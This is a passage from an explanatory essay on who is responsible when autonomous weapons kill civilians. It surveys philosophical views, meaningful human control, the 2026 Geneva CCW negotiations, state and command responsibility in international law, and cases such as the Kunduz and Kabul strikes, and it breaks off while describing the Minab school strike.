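Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which no one is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong to use. They compare the weapons to bridges. Engineers have to make a bridge reliable up to some standard, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If a bridge signposted for five tons collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses after a once-in-300-years rain, there may be no one to blame, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money.

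They think a company that sells a useful drug with a rare, harmful side effect may owe its victims compensation without being to blame for selling it. The same could be true, they think, of a robot that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, if no higher standard were morally required.

The obvious objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept a small risk, whereas civilians under a drone do neither. The army seems to be protecting its own soldiers at their expense. Simpson and Müller reply that we should compare the drone with the human soldiers the army would otherwise send. They illustrate this with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 of them will die:

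| Policy | Risk for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people at the expense of a few saves many lives but looks unfair, because those few end up in more danger than before. Making everyone safer, but some more than others, is easier to defend. Simpson and Müller think killer robots could do this, with the army's soldiers facing no risk and enemy civilians facing less than they do now. They would allow the robots only if civilians' risk of an unjust death was lower than with an all-human force, and as low as the technology could make it.

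The lorry driver is a difficult case for this argument, because he or she was in a neutral country and may have had little to fear from either side's soldiers. If drones stray over the border more often than shells or patrols did, a policy of using them could be unfair, making civilians in the war zone safer while putting people like the driver in more danger.

Sparrow could also reply that even if fewer people die, no one has taken responsibility for killing those who do. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow grants that several other criticisms fail to rule out autonomous weapons in limited roles against certain kinds of targets, and looks for a deeper objection in the foundations of just war theory. Simpson and Müller expect people to stop finding robots disrespectful as they get used to them, as happened with artillery. They may be right, but people can also get used to things that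 are wrong.

Simpson and Müller are probably right that a just war does not require a culprit for every death, and Sparrow already concedes this by making an exception for accidents. But it is debatable whether a death like the driver's counts as an accident. No one chose to kill that particular driver, but the army knew roughly how often such deaths would happen, and someone decided that rate was acceptable.

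### Blaming the group or the institution

Sparrow considers the programmers, the commander and the machine separately. Miller thinks responsibility can be collective, so designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger would share it with the commanders. This helps when a death results from many small failings, none of which would have been enough alone, but not when nobody failed.

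Another possibility is that the organisation itself is responsible. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) argues that states and other formal organisations can be moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on their reasons and the likely results, and act accordingly. Today's machines can't do this, so Erskine regards them as tools of the people and states that use them.

An organisation can even make a decision that every one of its members opposes. Suppose three officials at a ministry are deciding whether to buy a drone. They vote separately on whether the software is accurate, whether the crews are well trained and whether the maps are reliable, and the ministry buys the drone if a majority votes yes on each question. Each official doubts a different one of these and would personally reject the drone. But every question passes by two votes to one, so the ministry buys it.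 The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this sort of puzzle a discursive dilemma. If bad maps then send the drone over the border, it seems more natural to blame the ministry than any one official.

A defender of the gap can say that the officials are still to blame for accepting a foolish voting rule, and that if they are not, blaming the ministry adds little if it already has to pay compensation. By Sparrow's test for responsibility, a ministry is also no better a candidate than a drone, because it can suffer only through its members and the taxpayers, many of whom did nothing wrong. But this may be a reason to doubt the test, since a ministry can admit fault, explain what it did and change how it buys weapons, and victims' families often want those things.

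Spreading responsibility also has dangers. *Crimes of Dispassion* compares the process of killing with autonomous weapons to colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which people classified their victims by type and killed them through systems that spread responsibility. If that comparison is fair, it is a reason to be wary when an army says everyone shares the blame.

### Punishing the machine

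The Gradient's essay on punishing robots proposes giving them "machine guilt". When people criticised a robot, it would enter a state representing what it had done wrong and how serious it was, without feeling pain, and would then evaluate similar actions differently. The essay also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly controlled a robot called Robovie as it judged a game. Players had to find seven objects, and Robovie insisted that they had found only five when they had found more than seven. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, whereas none thought a vending machine could be accountable.

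This is evidence that people will blame robots, but not that robots deserve blame. If the army adjusted its drone's software after the strike on the lorry, most of us would call that a repair. The driver's family would have good reason to want it, but they would hardly think it had brought anyone to justice.

In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) defends a dilemma like Sparrow's. Machines that lack capacities very similar to ours can't make moral judgements as we do or answer for killing, so they should not decide whom to kill. Machines that have those capacities could be responsible, even if prior causes fully determined what they did. But Zárdai assumes they would also be conscious, and it would be cruel to create conscious beings just to send them to war.

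In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) tried to avoid questions about machine minds by proposing criteria for responsibility in a purely legal sense. Such criteria might settle who or what is legally liable, but they would leave open whether anyone is morally to blame.

### What philosophers still disagree about

Most recent writers, including Zárdai, Erskine, Miller and Wood, deny that today's machines can be morally responsible. Few think that the people who launch them bear no responsibility. Schieman grants that people are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what lethal robots do if we let them loose. The main dispute is still about the commander. Miller, Porter and Wood think that anyone who knowingly deploys a risky weapon is responsible for the harm it does, while Zárdai continues to hold that it would be unclear who was responsible for the deaths.

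For current drones, Sparrow's critics have the better case. A drone that matches images to a category is not a second agent whose choice could relieve the officer of responsibility. If the launch was reckless, the officer is to blame. If it was careful and justified, the critics can say who must explain the driver's death, but they have not shown that anyone is to blame for it. The two sides have yet to settle whether that is an injustice to the driver or just a terrible accident.

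## Third view: people are responsible only if they keep enough control

Many diplomats, lawyers and campaigners ask how much control people must keep over a drone, rather than whom to blame after it kills the wrong person. They use the term "meaningful human control" for the degree of control over a weapon that is needed for its use to be lawful and for someone to fairly answer for what it does.

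The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group, defended it with two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject. In the first, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the second, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without knowing what is happening. Since the second case does involve a person, human involvement alone can't be enough, and "meaningful" stands for whatever is missing.

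On this view, people are to blame for what a drone does only if they had enough control over it, and armies have a duty not to use drones that people do not sufficiently control. Without this duty, officers could escape blame by giving control away. An officer who launches a drone that nobody understands and nobody can call back has little control over what it hits but full control over whether to launch it. The officer therefore cannot use the lack of control as an excuse, just as a drunk driver cannot use slow reactions as one.

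People who accept this view still disagree about how much control is enough and whether someone has to exercise it during the flight or only before launch.

### Informed decisions, testing and training

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons. The components are:

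- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, well enough for them to control its use effectively.

None of these requires anyone to be able to stop the weapon after launch. That makes sense if the definition is meant to cover weapons that armies already use, since nobody can stop an artillery shell after it is fired.

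Other definitions are stricter. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) credit the researchers Ekelhof and Eklund with identifying what existing definitions have in common. These definitions too require training, good information and testing, but they also require that a person be able to step in while the weapon operates, with enough time to understand what is going on, and that someone be accountable for the weapon from its design until the army scraps it.

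By Horowitz and Scharre's components, the officer in the lorry strike could have had enough control even if the link failed at take-off. The officer would have needed to know what the software mistakes for a rocket launcher, how much civilian traffic to expect and how close the border was. If someone must also be able to step in, a drone without a link doesn't meet the standard. Neither does a drone whose soldier gets a blurred picture and two seconds to react, because an abort button gives no control if no one can use it in time.

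### Tracking reasons and tracing to a person

To explain why control matters for responsibility, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). According to that theory, people control what they do if it results from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. On their account, people can control a machine without steering it or holding a button, as long as the machine meets two conditions.

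They call one condition "tracking", which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. An army has a strong reason not to attack civilians, but the drone would have behaved the same way if the vehicle below had been a real rocket launcher, because both vehicles fit the description. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people as part of the system. If the officer had kept the search area away from roads, or the soldier could have seen the lorry and aborted, the system as a whole might have responded to the presence of civilians even though the software could not.

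The other condition, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

This condition can fail even if everyone knows their own field well. Suppose the engineers know that their software looks for long vehicles with tubes on top, but know nothing about the place where the army will use it. The officer knows that lorries carry pipes along the border road every morning, but thinks the software recognises launchers the way a soldier would. Nobody knows enough to see that the drone might mistake a lorry for a launcher. On this account, the army does not have meaningful control over the drone, and the people to question are those who should have made sure that the engineers and the officer talked.

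Tracking is harder to apply. A shell in flight does not respond to a family walking into the field where it will land, yet few people would say the gunners had no control over their gun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the gunners respond to such reasons before they fire, by checking the field. But the officer who launches a drone can say the same, so the condition may rule out fewer weapons than it seems to.

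### Control over the whole targeting process

Two Dutch government advisory bodies gave that answer in 2015. Their report on autonomous weapons, whose main conclusions the government accepted, distinguished the narrow loop of selecting and attacking a target from a "wider loop" that begins much earlier. In the wider loop, people decide what kind of target to attack, choose the weapon, set the time and place, and estimate the harm to civilians. The advisers thought these steps could amount to meaningful human control even if no one could stop the weapon after launch.

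In the lorry case, this view makes control depend almost entirely on the officer and the planners. They had to describe rocket launchers in terms that would exclude ordinary lorries, keep the area far enough from the border, and estimate how many civilians would be in it during that half-hour. The soldier's abort button helps, but the army could have had enough control without it.

Ekelhof, a lawyer who studies how armed forces choose targets, reached a similar position by examining ordinary air strikes. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she looks for control in the whole process of an attack, because a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target and may know little about it. Other people have already picked and studied the target, matched a bomb to it and estimated the damage. The pilot alone might well not have meaningful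 control, even though many people controlled the attack at different stages.

An inquiry that followed Ekelhof would go through the lorry strike stage by stage, asking who identified the area as a likely place for launchers, who tested the software against civilian vehicles, who checked the map and who approved the mission. This seems a good way to find out whether the army controlled its weapon. It is less helpful for assigning blame, because the control may be enough only when everyone's part is added together. If five people each had a fifth of the necessary control, the view that responsibility requires control does not settle whether all five are responsible or none of them is.

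### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control is the wrong requirement. They define it as supervision by an operator who watches the system, understands enough of what it is doing and can intervene. In their view, this is impractical in war because an enemy will try to jam the operator's link to the weapon, and a weapon that waits for a person loses the speed the army bought it for.

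They propose "meaningful human command" instead. It is modeled on mission command, which many Western armies use to direct junior officers. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leaves the rest to them. S. Kate Devitt had introduced the phrase in 2023 for a slightly different idea, that commanders could give machines instructions in advance, as patients leave instructions for their medical care.

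Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour because this serves the commander's purpose. When the message later arrives, the commander approves.

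Suppose the officer orders a drone to destroy rocket launchers without crossing the border, and the link then fails. If the drone treats the border as the vehicle treated its 5% limit, it may follow a suspected launcher into the neutral country. A commander can approve a late ambulance after the fact, but approving a strike afterward would not undo the damage. So for weapons, command would have to include some limits that the machine may never relax, and setting such limits looks very much like control.

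The comparison with junior officers also fails because a drone cannot be court-martialled and, as Hepworth and colleagues accept, the mutual trust on which mission command relies does not extend to machines. They reply that every use of a weapon follows from a chain of human decisions, and they want to hold the military unit as a whole to account. This is close to the first view, and it also leaves open which people in the chain are to blame.

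Their criticism of control also applies mainly to supervision. Ekelhof, the Dutch advisers, and Horowitz and Scharre all allow people to exercise control before launch, when jamming cannot interfere with it.

### The American standard of "appropriate" judgment

The United States avoids the word "control" in its main policy on these weapons. Since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the American government said "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use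 the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

"Judgment" is therefore a weaker requirement than "control". An officer can judge well when launching a drone and have no control over it a minute later. But the directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. The department has to test the weapons in realistic conditions, and their displays must be clear to trained operators and let them switch functions on and off. If the lorry drone were American, reviewers should have asked before launch how often it mistakes lorries for launchers and whether it stays inside its search area when satellite signals fail.

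Recent American documents suggest that people will be less involved in each attack. In April 2026 the military approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without making it public. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that it has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter says that a person initiates actions in today's systems, and it looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

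The doctrine also contains warnings against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which neither the directive nor the new chapter would require the department to continue.

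People who hold the third view should worry if software initiates attacks and the commander remains responsible for them, because the commander then has the same responsibility but less of the control that would justify it. The department could reply that the commander still decides whether to use such a system, and with what limits.

The president's memorandum of 5 June 2026 was supposed to bring a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the aim of adopting AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists reliable, steerable and controllable AI among the memorandum's goals. The department had still not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia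 weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which cites The Washington Post. The public standard was still the 2023 version, with its "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Meanwhile the department was preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He had also been in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over who decides how much control is enough. The company wanted its contract to rule out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. AP reports that Anthropic sued after the government took action against it.

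### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Over three years, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on a set of "elements" that a future agreement might contain.

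By then the experts had moved away from the word "meaningful". A working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had asked states in 2025 what they took this to mean. One of his questions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and attacks a target. This is the same idea as the Dutch wider loop, and states did not agree on the answer.

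Later drafts were more detailed. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two of the proposed measures: ensuring that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and ensuring that the weapon can be deactivated or neutralised. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed a ban on using these weapons where no one can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also welcomed requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

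On 3 September many delegations were ready to accept the draft in front of them. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session, the Swiss delegate calls it the minimum basis for moving forward, and the Brazilian delegate warns that any further dilution would be untenable. It was diluted anyway. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, IANS reports, and had several safeguards removed:

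- the requirements that the weapons operate in a predictable and reliable way
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Explainability, traceability and all references to design and development were also removed, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility in how people exercise judgment.

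The text that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September is not binding, but it keeps a requirement of human involvement. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair explained that the text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. The text also requires that people be able to understand the use and likely effects of these weapons in different circumstances, which resembles the tracing condition.

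Human Rights Watch had asked that the word "human" apply to both judgment and control. The chair and the Turkish delegate both speak of "control and human judgment", which could allow software to do some of the controlling. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey also reads them as allowing a weapon to perform autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier. The lorry drone, with its approved area and half-hour window, would easily meet that condition.

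The experts also agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon. The chair reads it as making the same distinction as the American directive, between weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people and weapons that choose their own targets from a category. The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably count as autonomous on that reading, because its software chose what to hit at the petrol station.

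Governments then met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a treaty within one year. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

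Other governments took positions in between. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists China, Iran and Ukraine among those open to a new protocol, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

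The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews reports that the experts may also recommend whether the accord should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

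According to Antena 3, the United States said that same week that Presidents Trump and Xi, who lead the two largest military powers, had discussed the need for human control, but it still hesitated to accept a binding treaty. Even if the two countries agreed that control is needed, it would remain unclear whether the officer's part in launching the lorry drone counted as enough control.

### Is the phrase too vague to decide a case?

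Almost every government can endorse human control because the phrase commits them to so little. Even Russia told the other members in September that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but added that each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control. Critics conclude that "meaningful human control" is too vague for an officer to know what to do, or for a court to know whom to blame. The American term "appropriate" and the experts' term "context-appropriate" have the same problem.

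Defenders can reply that many legal standards are vague. Drivers must take reasonable care and attackers must take feasible precautions, and no statute lists everything these standards require. Courts and military lawyers have worked out much of what the standards mean case by case. A list like Horowitz and Scharre's also gives investigators specific things to check, such as test results, training records and what the officer knew about the area.

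This reply deals with vagueness, but the competing definitions also contradict each other. Suppose the army tested the lorry drone well, the officer kept the search area clear of the border and of busy roads, and the enemy then jammed both the link and the navigation. The drone drifted across the border and hit the lorry. The definitions give different answers about whether people had enough control:

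| Version | Did people have enough control? |
|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre's components | Probably yes, if the officer understood the risk of jamming |
| Supervision with the power to step in | No, because nobody could abort the attack |
| Tracking and tracing | Doubtful. Someone may have understood the drone, but in flight it responded neither to the border nor to the lorry being civilian |
| The Dutch wider loop, or Ekelhof's whole process | Yes, if the planners had allowed for jamming |
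| Meaningful human command | Yes, if the orders covered what to do when the link and navigation failed |

This disagreement is about whether control before launch can be enough, so more court cases would not settle it. States would have to decide this themselves, and the talks in Geneva suggest that several of them do not want to. Court cases are also scarce because armies mostly investigate their own strikes.

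An inquiry into the lorry strike could make progress without settling on a definition. It could find out whether the officer knew what the software mistakes for a launcher, whether anyone had planned for jamming, and whether the soldier had a usable picture and enough time. The answers would help determine who is to blame, whichever definition is right. But investigators can get some of those answers only if the drone keeps a record of what it detected and why it attacked, and traceability was one of the requirements that states dropped in September.

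## Fourth view: the state and its commanders answer in law

An inquiry can usually establish whose army launched the drone that hit the lorry, even if it can't settle whether anybody had enough control over it, and many lawyers start with that fact. In international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual soldier deserves punishment. Individuals can also stand trial, but only if they had a guilty state of mind. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat state and individual responsibility as complementary. The rules on states hold a collective responsible for the violation, while criminal law deals with particular people.

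### Why the strike is the state's act

The main rules are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom. Under Article 4, the conduct of any organ of a state is an act of that state, and an army is an organ. Under Article 7, this remains true when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. The officer who launched the drone was acting as a member of the army, so the launch was the state's act.

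Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the objection that the officer only launched the drone, and that hitting the lorry was a separate event that no person carried out. She argues that attribution to the state is "unquestionable" once we understand correctly what an act of state is, and that otherwise it would be nearly impossible to establish that a state had broken the laws of war. The second argument only shows that accepting the objection would have bad consequences. But the objection would also wrongly excuse an army that laid a landmine, because the victim's foot set it off.

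A state also remains responsible for a drone after losing contact with it. It may no longer have "effective control" of the drone, but that is a test for when a state answers for outsiders, and an army's own officers are not outsiders. The test comes from a 1986 case in which Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom the Americans had trained, armed and paid. The International Court of Justice held that the contras' abuses would count as American acts only if the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The test would matter if the state had given the drone to a militia and the militia had launched it.

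The strike could be the state's act without being wrongful, because the laws of war do not forbid every civilian death. Attackers must aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions, and call off attacks they expect to do excessive harm to civilians. If the army did all this, it may not have broken any of these rules, even though the driver died. According to Bo and colleagues, it is hard to establish when an unintended harmful incident is a breach for which the state is responsible.

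The neutral country has a stronger complaint, because warring states may not carry their fighting onto neutral territory. The attacking state might plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply. But Article 23 rules out that defence for a state that assumed the risk of the event, and a state that flies drones near a border in a war where jamming is widespread has arguably done so.

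The Second World War provides a precedent for a state paying for mistaken strikes even though no one went to prison for them. On 1 April 1944 American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German target and killed 40 people. The United States paid $4 million that year, and in 1949 it agreed to pay about 62 million Swiss francs for all the damage its forces had done in Switzerland. After another crew bombed Zurich by mistake in 1945, the army court-martialled the lead pilot and the navigator, but the court acquitted both men.

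But the Americans wanted Switzerland's goodwill. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and national courts generally give foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. The driver's family would need their own government to take up the claim and the attacking state to be willing to settle it.

### Who carries out the attack

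A criminal court needs both a person who committed the forbidden act and a state to attribute it to. If software chose a lorry as the target, the defence might argue that the officer never attacked it.

Gaeta considers whether the machine itself could be acting. Some theorists define a criminal act as any outward performance, willed or not, so a robot acts whenever it moves its arm, even when a person is steering it by remote control. That seems far too broad, since it would also make a crane an actor. On the traditional theory, an act is a bodily movement that a person wills, which excludes machines. On a third theory, an act is conduct with an impact in the social sphere, and its defenders can say that today's systems do not yet have enough social standing for their movements to count as acts of their own.

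Gaeta concludes that whoever uses the weapon in an attack carries out that attack, including any unintended engagement that results. She compares the user with the driver of a Tesla in Autopilot mode that ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. A court convicted the driver. Tesla tells drivers to supervise the car, so the comparison works well for a soldier who is supposed to be watching the screen, but less well for an officer who cannot supervise a drone after launch because it has no link.

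Programmers are harder to hold legally responsible. Gaeta argues that they usually can't commit war crimes, because a war crime must be connected to a particular armed conflict and programmers generally work in peacetime. She reports that Marta Bo disagrees. Bo argues that programmers partly control how a weapon complies with the laws of war, even while soldiers are using it, so they could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta's argument is weakest for engineers who update a drone's software between missions during a war.

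### What the accused must have known or intended

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but attacking them by honest mistake, despite taking care, is not. The difficult cases involve what lawyers call recklessness, where an attacker knows there is a serious risk of hitting civilians and would prefer not to, but goes ahead anyway.

International courts have treated recklessness differently. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. As Gaeta reads its 2003 judgment, the attack had to be intentional, but recklessness about whether the victims were civilians was enough. The rules of the International Criminal Court require intent on both points. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) finds that international tribunals have accepted recklessness for war crimes only in specific, limited conditions.

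Suppose the officer knew that half the long vehicles on the border road were civilian lorries and launched anyway, because a rocket launcher might otherwise escape. Under the approach in Galić's case, the officer might be guilty of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court probably would not convict the officer of that crime, because the officer meant to hit a launcher. The court can convict someone who attacks a military target knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. But Gaeta thinks its statute does not cover other indiscriminate attacks, such as firing without aiming at any particular military target.

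If the officer never thought to ask about lorries, a conviction would be unlikely in either court. (The Yugoslav judges did write that it was enough if the attacker "should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status, which leaves prosecutors some room.)

There are good reasons for a demanding standard. Officers have to act on poor information, and someone who risks prison for every wrong guess may refuse attacks that would save lives. But the standard also gives officers a reason not to find out what their software mistakes for a launcher. National law can deal with some of this neglect. American military law, for example, makes it an offence to neglect one's duties, so a court-martial could convict a careless officer even if no international court could.

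### When a commander answers for other people's crimes

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes. The commander must also have known about the crimes, or been at fault for not knowing, and have failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them.

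A drone is not a subordinate of this kind. It can't commit a crime, because crimes require a state of mind, and its commander can't punish it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015) and concluded that the doctrine would not close the responsibility gap. Lawmakers could extend the doctrine by treating drones like soldiers, but it's unclear what this would add. If Gaeta is right, a commander who uses a drone is already the attacker and doesn't need to be the attacker's superior to be held responsible.

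The doctrine still applies to the people who use the drone. If the officer recklessly sends one drone after another over a busy road, and a general knows this and does nothing, the general may be guilty as well. But if the officer has committed no crime, the general can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. A law that requires intent to convict the officer can therefore protect the officer's superiors too.

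How much a commander has to find out depends on the court. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia, and the Yugoslavia tribunal's rules made commanders liable if they "had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes. The trial judges thought this covered commanders who lacked information because they had negligently failed to obtain it. In 2004 the appeal judges held instead that a commander had reason to know only if information available to him would have put him on notice, and that neglecting to gather information was not enough. They overturned most of his convictions and cut his sentence from 45 years to nine.

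Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if he or she "should have known". In 2009, at a preliminary stage of the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, judges read this as a stricter standard that requires commanders to take active steps to learn what their troops are doing.

If reports of strikes on lorries are lying unread on the general's desk, the general had reason to know and should have known, so both standards are met. If the general never set up any reporting, there may be no reports, and only Article 28's "should have known" standard is clearly met. That difference matters for autonomous drones, because a drone that sends back no pictures will not produce reports unless someone arranges to check what it hit. But even under Article 28, somebody below the general must have committed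 a crime.

### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes to stop relying on criminal law for such cases. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon could do something that seriously violates the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so there would be no war criminal. Factories and railways once raised a similar problem by injuring many people whom nobody had meant to hurt. Part of the answer was modern tort law, under which an injured person can be paid without proving a crime.

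A war tort would be a serious violation for which the state pays, whatever its soldiers intended. Crootof broadened the idea in a 2022 article, proposing that states pay for civilian harm caused by any kind of weapon, even in a lawful attack. Under the earlier version, the lorry driver's family would have to show that the strike broke the laws of war, which might require access to the army's maps and test results. The 2022 proposal would require them to show only that this army's drone killed him.

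The proposal would also give states a financial reason to test how their drones respond to civilian lorries. Critics could object that armies might come to see the payments as a price for killing, which would be low for poor victims if the amount depended on lost earnings. They could add that taxpayers would pay for officers' mistakes, and that governments might settle claims to avoid prosecuting anyone. But Crootof intends war torts to supplement criminal law, and the worry about a price is less serious than it looks because states often pay nothing now.

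It is much harder to see why powerful states would agree. The United States excludes combat damage from its main scheme for compensating foreign civilians and prefers condolence payments, which are voluntary and made without admitting fault. Evidence would also be disputed. In a war where both sides fly the same cheap drones, a family may be unable to prove which side carried out the strike.

### Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

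If the state and its commanders answer in law, we should be able to see them do so after strikes that people approved.

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. According to the military's investigation, they had taken off without a full briefing, their data link had failed, and the coordinates they entered led to an open field, so they picked a large building that seemed to fit the description. The hospital was on a no-strike list, and the crew gave headquarters its location just before firing, but nobody there realized that the location was on the list.

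The investigators found violations of the laws of war, and the military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as suspensions, reprimands and retraining. No one stood trial. General Joseph Votel, the regional commander, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent inquiry but did not get one.

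On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers in his car probably held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous", but within three weeks the Pentagon admitted that it was a mistake. An Air Force inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law, and the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. It offered the family condolence payments of an undisclosed amount and help in leaving Afghanistan.

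The Kabul strike led the Pentagon to launch a programme in 2022 that called for more planning before attacks, such as mapping where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on anonymous officials, who described small failures that added up.

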